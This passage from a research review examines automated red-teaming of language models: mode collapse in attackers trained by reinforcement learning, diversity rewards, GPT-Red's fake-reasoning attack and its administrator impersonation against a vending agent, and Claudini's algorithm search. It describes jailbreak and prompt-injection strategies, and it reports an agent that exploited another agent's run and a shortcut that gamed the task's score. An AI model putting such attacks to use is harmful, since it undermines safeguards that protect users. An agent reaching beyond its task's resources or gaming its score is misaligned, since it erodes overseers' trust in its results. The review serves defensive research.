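An auditor given 181 human-written seeds has to look in many places. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning tends to repeat whatever worked first, as the 2022 attacker did with its questions about invisibility. This repetition, called mode collapse, can leave most of the target's weaknesses untested even when the success rate is high.

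### The arithmetic of collapse

Suppose an attacker knows two strategies for getting a complete essay from the homework assistant. Calling the essay a prop for the school play works 90% of the time, and asking for one paragraph at a time works 60% of the time. If the attacker uses the first strategy with probability q, its expected reward is

0.9q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 + 0.3q.

This is highest at q = 1, so the best policy never uses the second strategy, even though that strategy works more than half the time. If both strategies worked 90% of the time, every value of q would earn the same reward, so the reward still wouldn't favor using both.

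A KL penalty changes the optimum. The objective is then E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where π is the attacker and π₀ the starting model. Define a new distribution over attacks y,

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the attacker, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

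If the two strategies were equally likely at the start, their ratio at the optimum is e^((0.9 − 0.6)/β). With β at 0.1, that is e³, or about 20, and the split is 95 to 5. With β at 1, it is 57 to 43. With β at 0.01, the attacker almost never uses the second strategy. An attacker that sampled strategies in proportion to their success rates would split them 60 to 40 and succeed 78% of the time, compared with 89% for the 95-to-5 attacker. A red team might accept a success rate 11 percentage points lower to test both weaknesses properly, but an objective that counts only successes doesn't reward the extra variety.

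The penalty also preserves the starting model's imbalances. If two strategies work equally well but the starting model uses one 1% of the time, the optimal attacker also uses it 1% of the time, whatever the value of β. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) adds that a heavier penalty keeps the attacker close to a starting model that may be bad at red teaming, so increasing variety this way greatly reduces the attacker's success.

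Training on small samples can make attacks even less varied than they would be at this optimum. GRPO compares each attack's reward with its group's average, so a strategy that works 60% of the time tends to become less likely when the rest of its group succeeds more often. Once the strategy makes up only 5% of attacks, it is missing from 44% of groups of 16, and training on those groups cannot reinforce it.

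### Measuring variety

Researchers mostly measure variety with the two scores introduced earlier, Self-BLEU for shared wording and the average cosine distance between embeddings for meaning. Both can indicate more variety when only the topic has changed and the method of attack is the same. For example, if a pupil asks for an essay on volcanoes and another on *Macbeth*, each time calling it a prop for the school play, the two prompts use the same strategy, but their embeddings may be far apart because the subjects differ.

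*CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much goal and strategy each affect the similarity between prompts, using prompts for 50 harmful goals. With one embedding model and one list of strategies, two prompts with the same goal and strategy had an average similarity of 0.717. The average was 0.649 when only the strategy differed and 0.347 when only the goal differed, so the goal had more than five times as much influence as the strategy. In the other three combinations of embedding model and strategy list, it had two to three times as much.

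One solution is to compare only attacks that pursue the same goal. Another is to remove the goal from the embedding, which Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, do by projection. They take the embeddings of many goals, find the directions in which these vary, and subtract each attack's component along those directions:

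φ_style = φ − Pφ.

Here φ is the attack's embedding and P is the projection onto the goal directions. What remains should mostly reflect the attack's style. Song and colleagues use a related method, LEACE, which removes everything about the goal that a linear classifier could detect. Across all the AdvBench goals, attacks from an earlier system, ADV-LLM, had an average distance of 0.305 before LEACE was applied and 0.004 afterwards, so nearly all their apparent variety came from the goals.

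Researchers can also count strategies directly. A judge labels each successful attack with strategies from a list, and the score is the number of different labels. More attacks will usually turn up more strategies, so a fair comparison uses the same number of successful attacks from each attacker. The count doesn't show how evenly an attacker uses its strategies, and it can't include a strategy that isn't on the list.

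### How much attackers narrow during training

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their AdvGRPO attacker had come to present almost every request as material for a thriller or crime novel. They tested two remedies based on token entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over every possible next token. Entropy is low when the attacker is nearly certain what to write next. The first remedy, adapted from PISmith, adds a bonus for entropy in the first five tokens, where the attacker usually commits to a strategy. The second, called OPEFO, adds no bonus but rescales each token's contribution to the update so that entropy stays roughly constant. The table compares three attackers that trained for 200 steps and then wrote eight attacks per goal.

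| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy at the end | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Success against GPT-4.1 | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding distance (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus made the attacks slightly more varied but lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points, and OPEFO made little difference. With the bonus, the attacker replaced some of the novels with screenplays, documentaries and training courses, but it still hid the request inside a fictional or professional setting. Raising the bonus's maximum weight from 0.1 to 0.15 made the output incoherent.

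Entropy doesn't distinguish new wordings from new strategies. An attacker with 1,000 equally likely wordings of the school-play excuse has an entropy over whole attacks of log 1,000, or 6.9. An attacker with two equally likely, unrelated strategies, each with one wording, has an entropy of log 2, or 0.7. A similar entropy bonus was essential to PISmith's success rate, so the bonus can help an attacker find an attack that works without leading it to a second strategy.

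Bullwinkel and colleagues compared trained attackers with one another. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, compared trained attackers with their untrained versions. In each of three runs, a Qwen2.5 14B attacker trained with GRPO, with success as its only reward, while a Phi-4 Mini defender trained with DPO. After every update, the attacker wrote eight attacks on each of 26 goals. The measure of variety was

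ADR(u) = Σ_b d_b(u) / Σ_b d_b(0),

where d_b(u) is the average cosine distance between the attacks on goal b after u updates. A value of 1 means that the attacks are as spread out as before training. Because each distance compares attacks on the same goal, a change of topic can't inflate it.

| After 24 attacker updates | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread relative to the untrained attacker (ADR) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
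| The same, for attacks of similar length | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Goals reached at the first attempt | 73% | 58% | 81% |
| The same, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of successes using a hypothetical or fictional framing | 79% | 63% | 32% |

The attackers' attempts became well over a third less varied as they became far more successful. All three attackers eventually reached every goal within eight attempts, so someone tracking only the success rate would have missed the loss of variety.

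The loss of variety wasn't steady. In the first run, the spread rose to 1.41 after one update and stayed above its starting value for eight updates. In the second, it reached 1.66 after two updates. Stopping early might therefore preserve variety, but these runs don't suggest a reliable time to stop. After eight updates, the first attacker reached 42% of goals on the first attempt with a spread of 1.08, whereas the second reached only 4% and its spread had already fallen to 0.84.

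Longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings, and the attacks grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length. Comparing attacks of similar length reduces the average loss from 38% to 30%, which suggests length accounts for about a fifth of the loss. The correction is rough because the longest attacks still varied in length.

Runs 1 and 3 lost about the same amount of spread in different ways. The attacker in run 1 relied on hypothetical framing for 79% of its successes, while the attacker in run 3 divided most of its successes among four strategies, with none above 32%. This is a good reason to report strategy shares as well as distances. The shares are approximate, since Tava assigned each attack to whichever of seven short descriptions had the closest embedding, and no person checked the labels.

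Tava also decided to end training after seeing the spread fall below the chosen threshold, which may make the final figures look more certain than they are. The experiment had no attacker that trained against a fixed defender, so it can't show whether training the defender reduced or increased the narrowing. Liu and colleagues found that self-play kept any one tactic below 30% of attacks. The results may differ because Tava's defender never caught up. The attacker's success rate against the current defender rose from about 4% early in training to about 40% at the end, so the attacker seldom had to abandon a strategy that worked.

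Narrowing can be much milder. Padmakumar and colleagues found that successful attacks from their trained attackers were only slightly less varied than those from the untrained model, and that their more successful attackers also produced more varied attacks. Each instruction to these attackers included an example and a disguise, which left them less freedom to keep using one kind of attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest varying their own attacker's instructions during training, but they hadn't tried it.

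### Rewarding novelty

Hong and colleagues make repetition costly. Their attacker maximises

E[r(x, y) − λ log π(y|x) + Σᵢ λᵢ Bᵢ(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is the attacker's instruction and y is the attack. The term −λ log π(y|x) is an entropy bonus. Each Bᵢ is a novelty bonus, and the λ weights set how much the bonuses matter. One novelty bonus is the negative of the attack's Self-BLEU against all earlier attacks, and the other is the negative of its cosine similarity to them.

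The novelty bonuses keep changing which attack scores highest. Suppose the school-play excuse still scores 0.9 for success but has lost its novelty bonus through overuse. Asking for one paragraph at a time scores 0.6 for success and, while it is still unusual, 0.5 for novelty. Its total of 1.1 makes it the better choice until the attacker overuses it too.

In the first experiment, a small GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters added a few words to the start of a film review, trying to make another copy of GPT-2 continue it with toxic text. The novelty bonuses made the attacks more varied in both wording and meaning without making them less successful. Against models trained to follow instructions, the bonuses also raised the success rate, presumably because the attacker explored more and found better attacks. Hong and colleagues compared this with a method that rewards variety in the target's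 replies, which barely made the attacks more varied. An attacker can earn that reward by reusing old prompts that happen to draw varied replies.

The evidence for greater variety is partly circular, because the experiment measured variety with the same two kinds of similarity that the bonuses penalised. When Beutel and colleagues later tried the method against GPT-4 Turbo, it raised the diversity score from 0.02 to 0.08, but they reported that the attacks still looked fairly uniform to the human eye. They also found that an attacker can easily raise its score by adding arbitrary text, so they penalised long attacks in all their experiments.

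Padmakumar and colleagues tried a different novelty term, which rewarded the attacker for writing something unlike attacks collected from the untrained model. In one configuration, this slightly lowered success on the training goals but raised it on new goals, and the successful attacks became more varied than those of the untrained model. In the configuration that had worked best without the term, training collapsed and the attacker almost never succeeded. Each result comes from a single run. The researchers tried only equal weights for novelty and success, so better tuning might prevent the collapse.

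Their reward also has a weakness that Hong and colleagues' doesn't. The reference attacks never change, so an attacker can earn the full bonus by repeating one attack that is unlike any of them. Comparing each attack with the attacker's own past output prevents this.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, aims to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward instead of finding the best one. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, applied this to attackers. Their reward can be written as

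R(y) = s(y)^(1/β) · π₀(y)^(1/γ).

Here s is the judge's probability that the target's reply is toxic, averaged geometrically over several replies. The second factor favours natural text, meaning text that is likely under the starting model. The constants β and γ control how strongly the reward favours toxicity and naturalness.

Training minimises the squared error

(log [Z · π(y) / R(y)])²,

where Z is a number that the system learns alongside the attacker. The error is zero for every attack when π(y) = R(y) / Z, which is exactly sampling in proportion to reward. This gives the training a corrective that ordinary reinforcement learning lacks. If the attacker uses the school-play excuse 95% of the time when its share of the total reward is 60%, the update makes that excuse less probable, even though it usually works.

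The 60-to-40 split is guaranteed only if β is 1 and the two strategies sound equally natural. With β at 0.1, the ratio becomes (0.9 / 0.6)¹⁰, or about 58, and the split is 98 to 2, which is less varied than the 95 to 5 under a KL penalty with the same β. If the reward in the KL-penalised objective is log s instead of s, its optimum is proportional to π₀ · s^(1/β), which is the GFlowNet's formula with γ at 1. A GFlowNet's variety therefore depends on the choice of reward and constants as well as on the algorithm.

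Lee and colleagues found these constants hard to set. In their example, the judge scored three grammatical prompts as almost equally toxic, but the starting model scored one as so much more natural that this prompt's total reward was over 10²⁴ times that of the other two. An attacker sampling in proportion to reward would almost never write the others. Reducing the weight on naturalness may lead the attacker to odd text that fools the toxicity classifier.

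Lee and colleagues' solution is a second stage of training. The system saves every attack from the first stage that passes a minimum score for toxicity and for naturalness. It then discards the trained attacker, returns to the starting model and trains it to imitate the saved attacks, giving each one equal weight regardless of how far it exceeded the minimum scores. This stage takes less than 5% of the total training time. They report more varied and effective attacks than earlier methods, and say that targets trained to refuse these attacks also resisted other attackers trained by reinforcement learning.

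The second stage matters most when the target usually refuses. *HarmAug* (2024) reports that a GFlowNet attacker collapsed against a safety-trained model because so few attacks earned any reward, and used the same retraining to address this. *Active Attacks* (2025) found that a GFlowNet could produce attacks that looked different but all fell into one category of harm. Attacks from a method with a novelty bonus also all fell into one category. The paper's own method, which adapts the environment during training, reached six of the 11 categories. This comparison is based on example prompts, which are weaker evidence than a count over all the attacks.

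Instability can also cause collapse. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, attribute part of it to the estimate of Z and to noisy rewards, which are common because a target can answer the same prompt differently each time. They compare attacks in pairs instead. If both attacks have the right probabilities, then

π(y₁) / π(y₂) = R(y₁) / R(y₂),

and Z cancels out. Their method also masks unreliable rewards and includes a term to stop the attacker from getting stuck on gibberish.

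*Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026) applied Lee and colleagues' two-stage method to attackers in English and Turkish. After supervised training on example attacks, the attacker succeeded 8% of the time, and its attacks had an average similarity of 0.62. After both stages, it succeeded 79% of the time with a similarity of 0.54, which Ozcam and colleagues acknowledge is still high. They didn't compare the method with ordinary reinforcement learning or test the two stages separately, so it is unclear which part of the training helped. The Turkish attacks were more alike than the English ones and lost much more of their success against a larger version of the target. This may be because a narrow attacker overfits to its target, but with only two languages to compare, other explanations are just as possible.

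### Separate goals and sequences of attacks

Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI split the problem in two. First, a language model produces a varied list of goals, which is easy because the goals don't have to work as attacks. It either invents them from a few examples or extracts them from an existing collection of human attacks. For each goal, it also writes a yes-or-no criterion for a judge to check. The attacker then learns to achieve whichever goal it receives. An additional reward keeps its attack similar to an example prompt for that goal, and since the examples differ, the attacks should too.

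Different goals don't guarantee different strategies. The attacker might ask for a satirical newspaper column every time and change only its subject. In the multi-step version, it therefore writes several attacks on the same goal in sequence, with the earlier ones in its context. From the second attack onwards, it earns

1 − max_t sim(φ_style(y_t), φ_style(y)),

where y is the new attack, y_t is an earlier one and sim is cosine similarity. Taking the maximum means that the new attack must differ from every earlier attack, because a near-copy of just one of them loses the reward. The system multiplies the rewards for success, variety and brevity instead of adding them, so the attacker can't make up for a repeated attack simply by succeeding.

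The table shows results for jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over three trained versions of each attacker and ten attacks per goal. Diversity is the embedding distance between attacks, and style diversity is the same distance after removing the goal.

| Attacker | Diversity | Style diversity | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
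| Hong and colleagues' novelty bonus | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Separate goals | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Separate goals, multi-step | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Separate goals, multi-step, rewarded for style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The last three attackers clearly offer a better balance than the one rewarded for success alone. Their advantage over the attacker with the novelty bonus is less certain, because that attacker's success rate had a standard deviation of 42 percentage points across runs.

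The goals had less effect than one would expect from the design. The success rates in the table count as a success any reply that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the reply met the specific goal, success fell to 15% for the single-step attacker and 3% for the multi-step ones. The attackers had mostly learned to elicit anything the classifier would flag, whatever their goal. Further tests showed that the reward for staying near the example prompt increased variety more than the reward for meeting the goal did.

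The problem didn't arise with prompt injections, where meeting the specific goal was the only way to succeed. The single-step attacker succeeded 32% of the time, the multi-step attacker 42%, and the version rewarded for style 35%. Style diversity was 0.62 for the version rewarded for style and 0.56 for the single-step attacker. The 0.56 figure has a standard deviation of 0.15 over three runs, so this is weak evidence of a gain. Separate goals seem to work best when the attacker can't earn reward more easily by satisfying a general classifier.

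### Rewarding neglected strategies

The entropy experiments led Bullwinkel and colleagues to suggest a reward defined over strategies or meanings instead of tokens. Song and colleagues built one into CoFiBreak, an attacker that plans a whole multi-turn conversation before seeing any reply. CoFiBreak adds two rewards to GRPO.

The first encourages different strategies. A judge labels the strategies in each turn, and the system works out p_k, the share of the conversation's labels that belong to strategy k. It also works out p̄_k, the average share across the group. The main part of the reward is

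−Σ_k p_k log p̄_k.

If fictional framing makes up 90% of the group's strategy use and role play the other 10%, a conversation that uses only fictional framing scores −log 0.9, or 0.11, and one that uses only role play scores −log 0.1, or 2.30. A second, smaller term favours conversations that concentrate on fewer strategies.

The second reward discourages the attacker from reusing one template within a strategy, such as the same persona and output format with a new request. It removes the goal from each attack's embedding, then measures the distance to the nearest other attack in the group and to similar attacks from earlier in training. The attacker can receive either reward only for conversations that pass a success threshold.

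Song and colleagues removed these parts in turn and tested each version on 30 HarmBench goals, with five attempts per goal. The target was Llama 3.1 8B, as in training. Diversity here is the distance between attacks on the same goal.

| Version | ASR@1 | ASR@5 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 66.7% | 93.3% | 0.259 |
| Without the strategy reward | 57.3% | 90.0% | 0.235 |
| Without the template reward | 60.0% | 93.3% | 0.177 |
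| Without erasing the goal | 70.7% | 100% | 0.220 |
| Success threshold set to zero | 41.3% | 86.7% | 0.321 |

The last row has the highest diversity and by far the lowest success at the first attempt. Failed attacks are easy to vary, and the diversity score includes them, so diversity scores are of little use without success rates. Removing either reward lowered both measures, but with only 30 goals, differences of a few percentage points in success may be due to chance.

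In the main experiment, CoFiBreak reached 98.8% of the AdvBench goals within ten attempts, while SEMA, the strongest earlier attacker on this test, reached 97.1%. Measured on embeddings with the goals erased, CoFiBreak's diversity was 0.363 and SEMA's was 0.174. CoFiBreak was trained to increase distances between such embeddings, so it should do well on this measure. Its advantage over some other attackers depends on the measure. For attacks on the same goal, without erasure, CoFiBreak scored 0.274, barely above AutoDAN-Turbo at 0.269 and GOAT at 0.266.

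Strategy counts are more convincing. Song and colleagues labelled successful attacks with a separate list of 397 fine-grained strategies, which they hadn't used in training. For the same number of successes, CoFiBreak used 1.6 times as many strategies as SEMA against Claude Opus 4.6, 1.9 times as many against GPT-5 Mini and twice as many against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The broader range seems to help against unfamiliar targets. CoFiBreak trained only against Llama 3.1 8B, yet its attacks reached 71% of the AdvBench goals against Claude Opus 4.6 within ten attempts, compared with 36% for Crescendo and 24% for SEMA. The most common successful strategy also varied by target. It was fictional framing against GPT-5 Mini and requests for step-by-step instructions against Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker that used only one of these strategies would have made one of the two models look safer than it was. But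 the more varied attacker didn't always do better, since SEMA reached 27% of the AdvBench goals against GPT-5 Mini and CoFiBreak reached 20%.

The training reward counts only strategies on a fixed list, a limit it shares with the archives of quality-diversity search. Having a judge label every turn also makes training more expensive, though Song and colleagues put the cost of outside models at only about $24 per run. The finished attacker needs no judge and writes an attack in about 0.05 seconds.

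### Training against many defenders

All of these methods change the attacker's reward for a given attack, while OpenAI's GPT-Red changes the attacker's opponents. In preliminary experiments by Wallace and colleagues, an attacker trained by self-play against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Including many defenders, especially ones robust to different kinds of attack, encouraged the attacker to probe each one for its own weaknesses.

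The earlier arithmetic shows why this can work without any reward for variety. Suppose the school-play excuse works on one defender 90% of the time and the paragraph-at-a-time request works 10% of the time, while a second defender has these rates reversed. An attacker that always uses the same strategy succeeds 50% of the time on average. One that chooses the right strategy for each defender succeeds 90% of the time, so reward alone now favours keeping both strategies. The attacker has to work out which defender it faces, which GPT-Red can do by testing drafts before it submits a final attack.

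Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then tested the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to particular defenders. However, the researchers don't report a comparable test for an attacker trained against one defender, or how often single-defender training collapsed. Their judgement that the final GPT-Red writes varied attacks even within one environment also comes from reading examples.

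Training an attacker against many defenders keeps its attacks varied only as long as no single attack beats them all. GPT-Red's fake chain-of-thought attacks worked reliably against a wide range of models. When an attack works that broadly, variety depends on how quickly the defenders learn to resist it through self-play.

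## Whether automated attackers find new kinds of failure

An automated attacker can switch between a dozen strategies and still use only ones published years ago. In a post on its earlier red-teaming research, OpenAI noted that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that didn't work. Attackers have since become much more successful, and some developers now describe the attackers' findings as new.

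### What counts as new

An attack can be new in its wording, in its strategy or in the failure it exposes, and each claim needs different evidence.

A pupil who asks a model for an essay and calls it a prop for the school film instead of the school play has only reworded a known attack. A researcher only has to compare a wording with earlier attacks to show that it is new, and almost anything a language model writes will pass that test. New wordings can still be useful, since a target may have learned to refuse only the old ones.

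The first pupil to ask the homework assistant for one paragraph at a time would have found a new strategy for a known kind of failure. To support a claim like this, researchers need to search papers, forums and contest entries from before the discovery, and run an experiment that varies only the strategy to show that it makes the attack work. If they claim that the attacker invented the strategy, they also need to rule out that the idea came from its instructions or training text.

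Suppose an attack reveals that the assistant gives simpler explanations to pupils who make spelling mistakes, which nobody had thought to check for. To call this a new kind of failure, researchers would need to show that it fits no existing description, explain why it is a failure, and find it outside the test.

### GPT-Red's fake reasoning

The best-known claim of novelty concerns GPT-Red's fake chain-of-thought attack, which the target may mistake for its own earlier reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that OpenAI's team called it a whole new class of attack that they had never seen. Wallace and colleagues are more cautious in a footnote to the GPT-Red paper, where they call the attack "independently novel" at the time of discovery and credit Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) with discovering it concurrently.

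People had used similar attacks earlier. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey that has since been updated, describes a 2025 attack by Kuo and colleagues that altered a model's reasoning and fed it back as part of a request. In August 2025, OpenAI was running a public contest with a $500,000 prize pool to find new vulnerabilities in its gpt-oss models (Weedon, 2025, *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*). Ye and a teammate presented a forged-reasoning attack at the closing symposium, according to Durner, a fellow contestant, in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*.

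The strongest evidence comes from a separate prompt-injection competition in late 2025. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) used language models to sort the contestants' attacks into 27 strategies, then checked the list by hand. Contestants had used "Fake Chain of Thought" 13,878 times, and it had the highest success rate, at 4.3% compared with 3.2% for all attempts, though most attacks combined several strategies. Many people were clearly using the idea before OpenAI published GPT-Red. The footnote doesn't say when GPT-Red discovered the attack, so it may have done so before OpenAI's researchers knew of these examples, but other people were using the attack either before then or soon afterward.

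Independently rediscovering a known attack is still an achievement for an automated attacker. In OpenAI's smaller self-play experiments, attacks of this type appeared only late in training. Self-play may have led the attacker to develop them. Alternatively, the starting model may have already produced them very rarely, and reinforcement learning made them more common because they succeeded. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by sampling many attacks from the starting model and searching its training text for earlier descriptions.

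*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* includes the kind of experiment needed to support a claim about strategy. Chatbots receive text with labels that show whether it came from the user, a tool or the model itself. Ye and colleagues argue that models judge the source largely by how the text sounds and often disregard the label. When they rewrote forged reasoning without its characteristic style but kept its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Replacing plausible arguments with absurd ones barely changed the rate (63% against 60%). The attack therefore succeeded mostly because it imitated the style.

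Their explanation also suggests that the attack is more like older ones than it looks. Using classifiers that read a model's internal states, Ye and colleagues measured how strongly the model treated a planted command as coming from its user. Across 1,000 ordinary prompt injections, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when this signal was weakest and 70% when it was strongest. Fake reasoning and fake user commands would then exploit the same weakness by imitating different sources. GPT-Red's attack is at most a new strategy for a known kind of failure, in which an agent obeys text it should only read.

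### The vending machine

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on Vendy, an AI agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy chats with customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practise on, and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, get Vendy to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

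GPT-Red achieved all three. Its attack on the real system used invented metadata to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator. Impersonating an authority is a very old trick, so the test is evidence that GPT-Red can adapt a known strategy to an unfamiliar system. It did this without full knowledge of Vendy's model or software, although the simulation must have helped a great deal.

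Training also seems to help with harder versions of familiar tasks. In another test, GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 each worked through ten tasks in which they tried to get a coding agent to leak data. Both could use lessons from earlier tasks in later ones. They progressed similarly on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

### Recombination in Claudini

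Some systems search for new attack algorithms instead of new attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents write programs that use a model's gradients to find effective inputs, as GCG does. The main task is harmless. The program has to find 15 tokens that make a model output a given sequence of ten random tokens. Its score is the loss

L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where x is the input and tᵢ is the i-th token of the target sequence. A loss of zero would mean that the model was certain to produce the sequence. Random sequences have no meaning to exploit, so a low loss is good evidence that the algorithm searches well.

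The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, started with 33 published methods and their results. In each round, it read the results so far, wrote a new method and tested it with a fixed amount of computation. Its sixth method beat the best result from a conventional tuning program, which had run 100 trials on each of 25 earlier methods. Its 82nd had a loss of 0.12, and 0.26 on sequences not used during development. The strongest earlier method had a loss of 2.45 on those sequences, even after tuning.

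To find out how much the agents relied on earlier work, the researchers repeated the experiment with GCG as the only starting method. Claude's best loss was then 2.12 instead of 0.12, and a GPT-5.5 agent's was 6.03 instead of 1.06. Part of this gap may reflect a worse starting point, since the full library included much stronger methods than GCG. But the agents in the restricted condition still had internet access, and Claude used a published method it found online. The GPT-5.5 agent noticed Claude's experiment running on the same computers and tried to build on its solutions, so the researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point.

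Most of the progress with the full library came from combining published methods and adjusting their settings. The method that reached a loss of 0.12 merged two of Claude's earlier methods, both based on published work, and went through dozens of changes to its settings. Claude's more original ideas were mainly ways to free a stuck search, such as replacing some tokens at random. Two methods with such additions reached losses of 0.37 and 0.90, so the most original ideas didn't produce the best result on this task.

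*Claudini* reports that its agents found no fundamentally new algorithms, but suggests that the setup may be partly responsible because agents had to test every idea with a complete attack run. The agents' best algorithms recombined existing methods and were developed on other models, but they still succeeded in every prompt injection test against Meta-SecAlign 70B, compared with an 82% success rate for the best tuned earlier method.

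The most surprising idea came from the GPT-5.5 agent within eight attempts. The input was longer than the target sequence, so the agent started the search with the target already in the input. This gave a loss of 0.09, lower than Claude's best, but did not improve the search algorithm, and the researchers told the agent to stop doing it. An unexpected result can therefore meet the stated goal and still need a person to judge whether it is a useful discovery.

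Nasr and colleagues found that their evolutionary search also relied on familiar ideas. Without specific guidance, it tried encodings, other languages, different file formats and disguises. They noticed no completely new strategy "at a glance", though they could easily have missed one among so many attacks.

### GPT-Red and human contestants

Comparisons of automated attackers with people mostly measure how often each succeeds, not how many new ideas each produces. In the late-2025 competition, which illustrates this problem, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Each of the 41 scenarios specified a user's task, a place for the planted text and a harmful action for the agent to take. The agent usually also had to hide the action from the user. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

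OpenAI reports that, on its own copy of the competition, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for humans. The human figure is probably an average over individual attacks, because the GPT-Red paper describes the comparison in terms of average success rates. GPT-Red, by contrast, could test and revise each attack on the target before submitting it. The 13% is unlikely to be the share of scenarios that people solved collectively. In the original competition, people found successful attacks in 35% of scenarios against Claude Opus 4.5, which held out in more scenarios than any other model. Unless OpenAI's copy was much harder, people must have done at least that well against GPT-5.1.

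The result is therefore good evidence that GPT-Red beats a typical contestant's attack, but much weaker evidence that it beats a large group of people. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't universally better, since people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it didn't consider. This comparison couldn't have measured that ability, because the scenarios, the harmful actions and the place for the planted text were fixed in advance.

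Human attackers also repeat themselves. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks by one contestant that worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. Each presented the conversation as a simulation with a special control panel. A red team that counted only successes might count these as 63 separate discoveries.

### Groups, individuals and scripts

Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with their evolutionary search on 29 prompt-injection scenarios, which covered several defences and models. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them using up to 800 queries per scenario. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

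The perfect human score is largely due to the size of the group, because only one person had to succeed in each scenario. The search ran only once per scenario, and its results usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so several fresh starts might have helped more than a longer run. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that people put different amounts of effort into different scenarios. Their experiment shows that a varied group found attacks that one run of the search missed. It doesn't establish that those attacks used new strategies, or that a group of varied automated attackers would also have missed them.

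Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 security challenges and report that users eventually solved a given challenge in 69.5% of cases with automated attacks, compared with 47.6% with manual ones. "Automated" mostly means that the user ran a script, which might only try variations of one prompt, so the study doesn't compare people with attacker models.

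The two groups also differed in ways that make the gap hard to interpret:

- A case counted as automated if the user ran a script at any point, even if most of the work was manual. Mixed cases had a success rate of 63.1%, and fully automated ones 76.9%.
- The initial rules labelled sessions with at most ten requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated. Users who gave up quickly therefore usually counted as manual failures.
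- Users had little reason to write a script for a challenge they could solve by hand in minutes. This would tend to give automation the harder challenges, but people who write scripts may also be more skilled and persistent.

The number of attempts alone could explain a large gap, since automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.

Two of the study's examples show the difference between new wordings and new strategies. One scripted session succeeded on its 614th attempt, after hundreds of small changes to a database query. On another challenge, a person succeeded on the 12th attempt by recasting the request as a guessing game. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people find a promising idea and then automate the search for variations. The examples support that advice, though researchers could have picked others in which a script found the better idea.

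### Strategies that people found first

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, mention three human strategies that "do not emerge naturally from automated pipelines": spreading an attack over several turns, putting a request in the past tense, and splitting it into pieces. They note that attacker models do use the first two when people have put examples in their instructions.

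This claim is now harder to maintain for attacks over several turns. AdvGRPO's attacker learned to adapt its later messages to the target's replies, and GPT-Red trained on some multi-turn tasks. But researchers decided to let these attackers send several messages. An attacker that can send only one cannot discover a multi-turn strategy, however creative it is. Earlier systems may therefore have lacked such strategies more because of their design than because of the models' abilities.

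Strategies similar to splitting have also appeared without specific guidance. Nasr and colleagues' search generated attempts to disguise requests with encodings and look-up tables, and an attacker trained at OpenAI learned to hide a banned word by encoding it. The underlying language models' training data probably described such tricks, so these examples don't prove that the attackers invented them. The evidence for the past tense is weaker still, because the example Panfilov and colleagues cite is Crescendo, and people wrote its instructions.

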